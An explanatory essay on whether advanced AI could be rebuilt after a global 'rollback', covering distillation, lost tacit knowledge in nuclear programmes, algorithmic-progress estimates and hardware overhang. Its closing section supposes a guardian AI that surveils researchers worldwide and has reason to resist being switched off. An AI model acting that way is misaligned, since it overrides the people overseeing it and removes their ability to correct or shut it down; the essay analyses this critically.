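A surviving model saves its owner a good deal of work even if it is weaker than the model people are trying to recreate, partly because the owner can train it further. Moonshot tested K3 in July 2026 and launched an improved version, K3.1 Pro, in October. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports, from a company statement, that Moonshot made it by upgrading K3 with much more computing power in post-training. The score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from about 56 to 61 per cent. Moonshot also published the new model's weights in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so other developers can start from the better model.

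The owner can also use the surviving model to produce training data. In distillation, a developer asks the old model many questions and trains a new one on the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with solutions generated by its much larger R1 model. Training on copied answers mostly brings a new model closer to the old one's level. To exceed that level, developers can generate many answers and keep only those that pass a check, which is feasible in mathematics and programming. Because of distillation, erasing a model's weights is not enough if someone has saved a large collection of its answers.

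Finally, the surviving model can help researchers with their work. Open models are not far behind closed ones at this, at least in published tests. PostTrainBench gives an AI agent a small language model and limited time on one chip, and measures how much the agent can improve the model by training it. Moonshot AI reports that K3 scored 36.6, compared with 41.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 34.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its notes, Moonshot ran all three models itself, on a different Nvidia chip from the one in the official test, so K3's two-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol means little. Improving a small model is also much easier than building a frontier one.

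OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of coding agents do not measure how much time the agents save. Google DeepMind published a more direct measurement in May 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system, which uses language models to write and test programs, had made an important part of the training software for Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. Today's systems are much more capable, but a large improvement to one step can still have little effect on the whole process.

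The same would be true of a rebuilding project. Suppose it takes 4 months of programming and 8 months of waiting for experiments and training runs to finish. An AI that made the programming ten times faster would cut the total from 12 months to 8.4. Even an AI that did the programming instantly could not bring it below 8. To save more time, the AI would have to help researchers choose better experiments, so that they needed fewer, or find ways to train the model with less computation.

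## Whether the knowledge of how to build AI can be lost

The common claim that nobody can uninvent a technology is only partly true of nuclear weapons, the case scholars have examined most closely. If the claim is true of AI, a rollback could destroy every AI chip, factory and weights file and still leave many people who know how to start again.

### Uninventing the bomb

The best-known challenge to the claim that such knowledge can't be lost is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, learned through practice, as well as physics. If design stops and the last designers train no successors, that tacit knowledge will be lost. Someone could still develop nuclear weapons again, but would partly have to reinvent them.

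Much of the evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support. They still needed four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their paper. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

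These delays had other causes too. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, and a 1946 American law cut Britain off from its former partners. Both countries' first bomb tests succeeded, so inexperience may have slowed their work but didn't make it fail.

A better comparison is Livermore, the second weapons laboratory that the United States founded, in 1952. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down, according to the historian Michael Aaron Dennis in *The Less Apparent Component* (2013). Their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device stayed standing. Livermore had trained staff and did not have to build a nuclear industry first, so inexperience is a more likely explanation here. But its designers also chose to try new materials and techniques, which raised the risk of failure.

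Sometimes the missing knowledge is trivial. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how many of Iran's early centrifuges destroyed themselves, although the engineers had all the materials they needed. They eventually discovered that technicians had assembled the machines with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the spinning parts. Finding this out by trial and error probably took them some weeks.

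MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers. By then the laboratories had put much of their understanding into simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but the designers insisted that the programs could not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people had full experience, and many were retiring. Dennis says there were 50 such people at the height of the Cold War, and that the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer. The designers had an interest in presenting themselves as irreplaceable, since the United States had recently stopped nuclear testing, but Livermore's failures suggest they were at least partly right.

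MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their claim. They expect textbook physics to survive anything short of a social catastrophe, and they accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly. Dennis is even more cautious and calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower". A programme without this knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but a country with enough money and time can acquire the skills.

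### Skills that lapsed after the last nuclear test

The United States has since run something close to an experiment by stopping explosive nuclear testing in 1992. A 1993 presidential directive required the weapons laboratories to be able to resume testing within two to three years. They kept staff at the Nevada test site, held exercises and maintained a list of retired experts they could call back.

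These precautions did not work well. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) cites a 2021 Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study that found the United States would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John C. Hopkins, a former associate director of Los Alamos, said that testing would "have to be reinvented, not simply resumed".

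Ritchie uses the case to distinguish two kinds of decline. In weak decline, people stop using a technology but keep everything needed to restart it. In strong decline, the experts leave, the equipment decays and the organisations that brought them together disappear. The American case suggests that weak decline can become strong decline even when a government pays to prevent it. Ritchie does not think any disarmament is certain to last, because a state that made rearmament a national priority, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed. Reinvention may not take very long. In 2017 the Department of Energy planned on 6 to 10 months for a simple test and 5 years for one that would help develop a new capability.

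Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke, whose work Ritchie discusses, place more emphasis on repair. They argue that knowledge in a weapons programme always needs maintenance, and that after 1992 the laboratories maintained it with simulations and expensive experimental facilities instead of nuclear tests. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) likewise describes scientists who stayed on and tried to train a new generation to look after devices they could not test. So a skill can partly outlast the activity that produced it if an institution is willing to pay for a substitute. After an AI rollback, a government that hoped to break out of the ban would have a reason to pay for one, though most governments would not.

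### Fogbank and smallpox

Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, is a clear case of lost knowledge. The United States stopped making it in 1989. When it later needed more to refurbish warheads, few records of the process remained, and almost all the people who had made the material had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the resulting problems had cost $69 million and delayed the work by at least a year.

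Los Alamos later explained that part of the difficulty came from an impurity in one of the raw materials. The original process had depended on it, but modern cleaning methods removed it. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of everything they knew would have left it out. Engineers eventually made Fogbank again, helped by government money, finished samples in existing warheads and the knowledge that the material had worked.

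Smallpox raises the opposite problem, because the most important information about the virus is explicit. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and the only acknowledged stocks are in two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. Governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy them. Supporters of destruction fear an accident or theft, while opponents want to keep the virus for research on vaccines and drugs.

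Scientists have published the smallpox virus's genome, and nobody can withdraw every copy. In 2015 an expert group advising the WHO concluded that advances in biology had made it possible to recreate the virus, so the risk of smallpox returning would never disappear completely. Destroying the last samples might therefore not eliminate the virus permanently, though recreating it would still take specialised skill and facilities.

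### What AI researchers have written down

Much of the knowledge behind machine learning is public, as in the smallpox case. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in a public paper in 2017. The mathematics is mostly the linear algebra, calculus and probability that science students learn at university. Developers also publish their programs, which are more useful than written descriptions because people can run them without fully understanding them.

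Dennis describes a similar change in biology. PCR, a technique for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers then built the skill into machines that any laboratory can buy. AI developers build much of their skill into software libraries, which people can copy for free.

GPT-2, an early language model, is an example of how much people can achieve with public code. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. Six months later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students from Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, released their own version. They had adapted another project's public code and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

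Reproducing GPT-2 has since become far cheaper. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, estimates that the original training run cost about $43,000. In July 2024 he reproduced the model in 24 hours on one server with eight H100 chips, for $672, using a program he had made public. By early 2026 another of his public programs could reach GPT-2's level on the same kind of server in about three hours, for less than $100.

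Better chips account for part of the fall in cost since 2019, and a rollback would remove those chips. But the time fell from 24 hours to 3 on the same hardware because of better methods, data and software, although Karpathy used different tests to judge the two results. Anyone with a copy of the program would keep that improvement. Eight V100s, the 2017 chips discussed earlier, have about an eighth of the rated speed, so they might do the same job in a day.

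GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, however. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed perform about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in a day. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, OpenAI used roughly 200,000 times as many to train GPT-5. Success with GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that newcomers could manage a run of that size.

### What they have not written down

Large training runs are difficult partly because so much equipment has to work at once. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, its engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. They had to find each fault and restart the run without losing much work. Training can also become unstable for reasons that are hard to identify, and engineers must then decide whether to wait, change a setting or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

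Engineers can write some of this down. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of an earlier run, in which hardware failures had led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. A new team could use it to learn which problems to expect. But its lessons are tied to particular chips, networks and software, so they would be less useful to a team working with whatever a country managed to build after a rollback.

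Judging which ideas are worth trying at full scale is also difficult. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones. Researchers learn to judge this by watching large experiments succeed and fail, and they could not keep the skill in practice without large clusters. Nuclear weapons designers faced the same problem when testing stopped. AI researchers might find it harder to create a substitute for large experiments, because simulating a large training run would itself take a lot of computation.

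Developers also keep many methods secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method. If a rollback dispersed such a company's staff and destroyed its files, some of its methods could disappear. Scher suggests that public knowledge is perhaps only several months behind the leading companies, so the loss might not matter for long. An engineer can also remember a good idea without taking any files, and Scher points out that a secret about algorithms is often a small piece of information, which makes it hard to protect.

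### How many people could do it again

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. They first counted the contributors that six developers listed for particular models. The lists ranged from 168 people for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 and totaled 2,708. Some companies, including Anthropic, publish too little for such a count, so Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies together employ about 5,000 technical staff.

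A much smaller group may be essential. In 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. This is one manager's impression, and managers competing fiercely for staff may underrate people who have never had the chance to lead such a project.

Many more people could learn to build advanced AI. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), 22,400 people published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2018, 19 per cent more than a year earlier. Scher and colleagues put attendance at top AI conferences at about 70,000 and note that 4.8 million students have taken one popular online course in machine learning. Most of those students could not build a frontier model, but a new project could recruit and train the best of them.

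Training AI developers seems to take much less time than training bomb designers. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both started in 2023. DeepSeek released V3, which came close to the best models, at the end of 2024, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. New organisations with fewer than 200 listed contributors thus got near the frontier in about two years. But they had advantages that would be scarce after a rollback, including modern chips, staff with relevant experience and a worldwide community that published new methods every week. DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had also been running its own AI clusters for years.

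### Knowing that it can be done

Even if every expert died and every program vanished, people would still know that advanced AI is possible. The first builders of a technology lack this knowledge, and it is hard to acquire. As Dennis recounts, the American armed forces at first took little interest in a nuclear weapon. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, had three scientific committees study the question before he asked President Roosevelt to approve a full-scale effort. Even in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos were not sure that their plutonium design would work, which was one reason for testing it. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible.

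This certainty makes it much easier to fund a project. Suppose a training run costs $2.3 billion, the estimated price of enough V100s for the large run in the earlier example. An investor who sees a 5 per cent chance of success needs a prize worth more than $46 billion. If the investor is almost sure that the method works, the prize only has to be worth a little more than $2.3 billion. Before 2020, few people would have risked that much on a language model.

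Knowing roughly how something was done also saves a great deal of searching. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, but it did not publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. OpenAI has claimed that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would make the example less clear-cut if true. DeepSeek at least knew what kind of training to try, and that it was worth trying on a large scale.

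The basic method for building today's systems can be described in a few sentences. Developers train a very large transformer to predict text, then train it further on tasks where a computer can check the result, using far more computation than seemed reasonable a decade ago. Journalists have explained this to the public many times. A team that knew only this much would have to rediscover thousands of details, but many take little computation to find. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the capacity of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in under four days. The value of other innovations is apparent only in large training runs, so a team without many chips might find them and not recognise their importance.

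A rollback could not safely remove the knowledge that advanced AI is possible, because people who had forgotten this would see no reason to keep guarding against AI's return.

### How long the skill would last

The knowledge most easily lost is the practical skill of running large projects. Suppose 5,000 people have it when the rollback happens, and that every ten years half of those remaining die, retire or become too out of date to help. The number would take about 46 years to fall to 200, roughly the size of the DeepSeek-V3 team. If only one in ten of them were willing to join a forbidden project, the number would start at 500 and fall to 200 in about 13 years.

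The ten-year figure is a guess. The Fogbank and nuclear testing cases suggest that an organisation can lose important skills within one or two decades, mainly as its staff leave. AI researchers are mostly young, so many would still be of working age 30 years after a rollback. But their methods change every few years, and detailed experience of one generation of chips may be little use on another. An out-of-practice expert would probably still relearn the work faster than a beginner could learn it.

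An experienced person can also teach others what published papers leave out. In the 1930s, physicists found it very hard to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, from the papers alone. Dennis writes that Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists in the country, hired a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented the machine. After an AI rollback, a few former engineers might do the same for a new team, which could also get answers to many of its technical questions from any open model still running.

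Carrigan draws a related lesson from the spread of nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for peaceful research by former weapons scientists so that they would not sell their expertise to other countries. The feared exodus to hostile states never happened, even though the payment programmes made slow progress. Carrigan found that countries with successful nuclear programmes rarely relied on foreign recruits. They sent their own students to foreign laboratories, often civilian ones, and brought them home. Governments that tracked only where former AI researchers went to work might therefore miss the people who came to learn from those researchers.

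The loss of skill matters less if chip factories are gone as well, because people could study during the years it took to rebuild them. They could read the old papers, train small models and repeat many of the experiments that need little compute, but they could not practise large training runs until they had enough chips. Given how quickly DeepSeek and Moonshot learned, that practice might add one or two years to the wait for hardware, or somewhat longer if the original experts were dead. It could take less time if an AI model that was good enough at AI research survived. Scher warns that once such systems exist, a secret project will need chips but no longer human experts.

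### What forgetting would ask of a free society

Practical skills can fade without censorship if people stop using them. American expertise in nuclear testing declined because nobody carried out tests, even though the government was trying to preserve it. Skill at large training runs would fade too if nobody had the chips to practise. Exemptions for some AI services or scientific supercomputers would slow the loss, because the engineers who ran them would stay familiar with large clusters even if they never trained a new model.

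Written knowledge would not fade in this way. To remove it, governments would have to find papers, textbooks and programs in libraries, universities and private homes worldwide, and stop teachers from explaining their contents. They would also have to decide how much related science to suppress. The mathematics of training a neural network is useful in engineering, statistics and physics, and a student who knew it could work out much of the rest from a short description.

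The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is one American precedent for controlling dangerous knowledge. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had worked it out independently. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law was compatible with free speech, as Scher and colleagues note. Nuclear weapons information was also easier to control than AI research, because most of it started inside a guarded military project, while AI researchers have been publishing their work for decades.

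The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict new research, including publishing and teaching it, but leave people with what they already know. Some expertise would have to survive for the restrictions to work, because inspectors need to be able to recognise a forbidden training run. If the restrictions lasted for decades, governments would have to train new inspectors in some of the skills they hoped everyone else would lose.

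## Hardware overhang and how fast dangerous AI could return

If people keep improving AI methods after a rollback, they will need fewer chips each year to rebuild a dangerous system. Eventually even a small hidden group of chips will be enough. How soon that happens depends mainly on how fast methods improve. Published estimates of that rate range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Two kinds of overhang

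A hardware overhang exists when there are more chips than current methods or rules let anyone use, so AI capability can jump when the methods or rules change. For training, its size is the largest run that existing chips could complete divided by the largest run that anyone carries out. If a country's chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, but a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations, the overhang is a factor of 1,000.

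An algorithmic overhang is the improvement in methods that builds up while hardware is missing or forbidden and takes effect when the hardware returns. Its size is the efficiency of the best known methods divided by the efficiency of the methods behind the last full-scale model. If researchers make training 50 times more efficient while the chips are gone, a developer who gets the old chips back can train with 50 times the effective compute of the original run.

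The idea of a hardware overhang is older than today's language models. In *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered a world in which computers become powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone can write the software. Whoever then wrote it could run many copies at once. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this a "computing overhang" in 2012, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

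These writers used the term for chips that would sit idle because the software to use them didn't exist yet. By 2023 people were also using it for chips that would sit idle because of rules. That February, OpenAI argued that building AGI sooner might make progress more gradual, because there would be fewer unused chips for it to run on. In March an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and critics objected that unused chips would accumulate during the pause.

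| Kind of rollback | Unused chips | Unused methods |
|---|---|---|
| Erase weights and forbid new training | The full stock, growing while factories run | Grow if research continues |
| Destroy chips but let research continue | Few or none | Grow every year |
| Destroy chips and stop research | Few or none | Stop growing |

Without a ban on training, erasing weights would create no lasting overhang, because developers would use their chips to retrain the models within months. Yudkowsky worried about a hardware overhang, in which better algorithms might one day allow old GPU farms to run AGI.

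Stopping research would not undo earlier discoveries. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### How fast methods have improved

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers the longest period, from 2012 to 2023, during which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. The study used 230 language models and judged each by how well it predicted text. It started with a formula that relates a model's prediction errors to its number of weights and the amount of text it trains on. The researchers then assumed that each weight and each piece of text became more useful every year at a steady rate, and fitted those rates to the data.

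This study left out post-training. It also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the original researchers accepts that this may be a serious flaw. One critic calculates that growth could have been up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a sixfold improvement each year. They combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then related the score to training compute:

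capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6.

The weak point is the estimate of *k*, which rests on only 12 of Meta's Llama models, in three families. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold yearly improvement and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

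The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. He estimated how quickly the training compute needed to match a level of ability falls once some model has reached it. For each of a series of scores on a combined test, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the requirement fell 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An average using weights that Scher chose himself gave about 60-fold.

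Catching up is easier than leading because later developers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the answers of stronger models. Scher's figures include these advantages, along with some gains from post-training. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew had learned from larger ones, to isolate the effect of the final training run.

Scher's method probably also exaggerates the trend. It picks the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so an underestimate of training compute can set the trend. Newer developers may have trained their models specifically for the tests. Models that reason at length before answering also appear to need less compute than they do, because the figures leave out the compute they use to answer.

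A critic suspected that the high estimates came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed them and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic expected the compute needed to reach one particular score to fall about 13-fold in the following year. Scher's best guess for catching up is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

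Epoch AI reviewed all these estimates, and its best guess is that training becomes ten times more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. Better designs alone can't easily explain such rates, because at tenfold a year training would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks that much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other models. In one early case, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute.

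Prices are a rough check on these figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a study of what companies charge for using models of a given ability, which put the improvement at about threefold a year after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. However, the study measures the cost of running models, which can change at a different rate from the cost of training them.

### Working out the return time

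Suppose that the first dangerous model took a training run *G* times larger than any that people can still carry out. If methods improve by a factor *r* each year and nothing else changes, the largest feasible run matches the original in effective compute after

*t* = ln(*G*) / ln(*r*) years

In the earlier example, 29,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A group left with six H100s would have about 1/5,000 of that computing power.

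| Yearly improvement (*r*) | Where it comes from | Gap of 100 | Gap of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 years | 7.8 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 2.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
| 16 | Catching up, median | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 60 | Catching up, weighted average | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If a dangerous model took 10²⁶ operations to train, it would need 100 times the limit. Better methods would bring that requirement down to the limit in one to four years if research continued freely, so the treaty would also restrict research.

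Destroying enough chips to cut the largest feasible training run by another factor of ten would delay the return of dangerous AI by only 2.1 years if methods improve threefold a year, and by about seven months if they improve 60-fold a year. Any regrowth of the chip stock would shorten these delays.

The survivors could also train for longer, but this would not help much. At threefold progress, a run of 11 months instead of 100 days would save about 13 months of waiting for better methods but take nearly 8 months longer to finish. At 60-fold progress, waiting for the new methods would be faster.

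Survivors who did not know the best methods would need more time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Closing a 61-fold gap would take 3.7 years if efficiency improved threefold each year, or 1.5 years if it improved 16-fold each year.

The catch-up rates depend partly on having stronger models to learn from. If the rollback had erased those models and people had saved few of their answers, one of the lower rates would be more realistic, even though the survivors would be trying to regain a known level. If an open model such as Kimi K3 survived, its answers would help a small project only up to roughly K3's level, and six H100s have less than a third of the memory needed to run it.

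### Improvements that need large computers

The formula treats a better method as equally useful at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same assumption in its model of AI progress but warns that the assumption may be wrong.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements to measure how much compute each one saved. They compared modern transformers with the LSTM, a leading design before 2017. Most single improvements reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold improvement that the threefold yearly rate implies for 2012 to 2023.

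Much of the difference may come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues set a harder target for text prediction, which takes more compute to reach, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. They extended this trend to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the changes they considered. Most of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, and the benefits of both grow with scale. Larger training runs that made a few old ideas more valuable may therefore explain part of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas.

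Developers who never scaled up would have gained far less from better methods. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues think methods may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, or about 35 per cent a year. At that rate, closing a 5,000-fold gap would take 28 years.

That is too slow for the survivors in the example, because a single H100 can perform 10¹⁶ operations in less than half a minute. With six H100s they could complete runs of about 2 × 10²² operations, large enough to benefit greatly from the transformer. But they would gain less than a leading company would have from future methods that work best in very large runs. Some of the methods behind the original dangerous model would also work less well on six chips, so the true gap could be larger than 5,000.

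These conclusions rest on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the trend runs to around 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or post-training.

By contrast, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that technical progress helped models below the frontier most. It attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods that all developers shared became only 7.5 times more efficient. Small models may have gained mostly from good data and from copying larger models, two factors that the experiments with LSTMs and transformers left out. If so, small projects would struggle to make progress once there were no larger models to copy.

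### Whether research would slow without chips

All the measured rates of improvement in AI methods come from periods when researchers had more chips each year. After a rollback they would have far fewer, and nobody has measured how fast methods improve when chips are scarce.

Some important ideas needed very little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that about half of 36 innovations had needed no more than eight H100s. It also estimated that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Six H100s could repeat them in under five hours. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result. Developers still needed many chips at once to test some of these.

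Barnett expects researchers with few chips to run smaller experiments, give up sooner on poor results and look for methods suited to small machines. He concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that showed which ideas still helped in large models. In a comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a reader argues that papers present tidy stories that omit the trial and error behind them. The commenter believes that if computing had never become cheaper, most of the clever ideas would not have appeared, and people would have spent their time on small adjustments of no lasting value.

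The compute used to develop new ideas has also been growing. Barnett found that it rose about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took a significant amount. If that continued until 2028, a typical such innovation would take 10²⁴ operations, or about 13 years on six H100s. But the trend reflects what researchers used when chips were plentiful, and they might have managed with less.

Economists have tried to estimate how far skilled researchers can make up for missing chips, but the two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gave opposite answers. In the basic model, researchers could largely replace compute. When the model allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra research effort was almost useless without more compute. The right answer depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large ones.

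Better training methods cannot always make up for a lack of computing power. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length might have been a waste of time. But it also observes that capabilities had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and credits better data. Some such progress might continue after a rollback, at least where people could write or check the data without help from a large model.

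On balance, research would probably slow down, but no one can say by how much. If each year's improvement took two years, all the return times would double. A gap of 5,000 would then last 15.5 years instead of 7.8 at the threefold rate, and 6.1 years instead of 3.1 at the 16-fold rate.

### Whether a gap would make the return more sudden

Some people who worry about dangerous AI oppose a long halt because they fear AI would advance too suddenly when it ended. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, the two together increase effective compute 15-fold a year. A developer who regained 5,000 times as much hardware all at once could make a leap in one training run that would otherwise take more than three years. Safety researchers would have no chance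 to study intermediate models, find their faults and improve safety tests.

Opponents of a halt prefer to keep developing AI slowly under supervision. They argue that safety researchers need capable models to study and can also use them to help with the research. Researchers might learn less from a decade of thinking about weak models than from a few years of careful work with stronger ones.

Supporters of a halt reply that whoever can enforce it can also control how it ends. Governments could allow each new training run to use three times as much compute as the last. Eight such steps would cover a 5,000-fold gap in compute, and with six months of testing after each, the return would take four years. Researchers would get intermediate models, and they could start with what they had learned during the halt. If the halt also covered research on AI methods, fewer new methods would be ready to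 use when it ended.

This answer assumes the agreement lasts until its planned end. People who have run war games of such agreements report that the agreements often break down. If one government left after 15 years, others might rush to train the largest models they could, using every method accumulated by then. The danger would be greatest if they had kept their chips. If both the chips and the factories were gone, hardware would return gradually, which would limit the first jump in capability.

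The first large models might also be weaker than their builders expected, because nobody would have tried the new methods at that scale. This could make the jump smaller, but the lack of testing would also make the results harder to predict. If a method worked unusually well in large runs, the jump might be bigger than anyone had planned for.

A secret project could surprise the world even without a sudden jump in hardware. Its models might improve steadily for years on the same few chips, but outsiders wouldn't see any of them until one was already dangerous.

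## Keeping dangerous AI from being rebuilt

If an AI carries out a rollback, someone has to decide what happens to it afterwards. If it stays on as a guard, the world still contains an advanced AI, and everyone depends on it remaining trustworthy. If it switches itself off, people alone have to keep dangerous AI from being rebuilt, as governments would after a rollback they managed without an AI.

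### A guardian that stays

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked in an article whether humanity should build a "global AI Nanny". The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a large force of robots. It would hold back the development of much more powerful AI until people understood it better. Goertzel also wanted it to help abolish disease and scarcity, and to stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its work.

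A guardian like this would have to look for much more than large data centres. Someone might hide old chips, run a saved copy of a dangerous model, or divert a few per cent of the output of a factory that makes ordinary processors. An AI could find many such projects from electricity use and shipping records. New training methods would be harder to detect because they might exist only on one laptop or in one person's head. To find them, the guardian would have to read researchers' files and listen to their conversations.

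Correcting the guardian would also be difficult. Goertzel gave the Nanny a strong inhibition against changing its own goals, which would keep it stable but also preserve any mistake its builders made. He therefore wanted it to consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misunderstood its goals, and to avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Both safeguards rely on the AI's judgement of who is thoughtful and what the majority would oppose.

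An off switch would be a firmer check. But a guardian AI whose goal is to prevent dangerous AI has a reason to resist being switched off, since somebody might then build a dangerous AI. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown even when these conflict with its other goals, and nobody has yet shown how to make a very capable AI reliably corrigible. Governments would also have to agree on who controlled the switch. If any one of them could use it, the guardian would last only until the first government wanted advanced AI back, but if all of them had to agree, a single government could keep a faulty guardian running.

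The most common moral objection is that a guardian AI would suppress humanity indefinitely. Goertzel tried to prevent this by requiring his proposed AI Nanny to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Even so, several generations would live under a system they had not chosen and could not remove. Supporters can reply that people killed by a hostile AI have no freedom either, but this justifies a guardian only if the danger is real and no milder arrangement would contain it.

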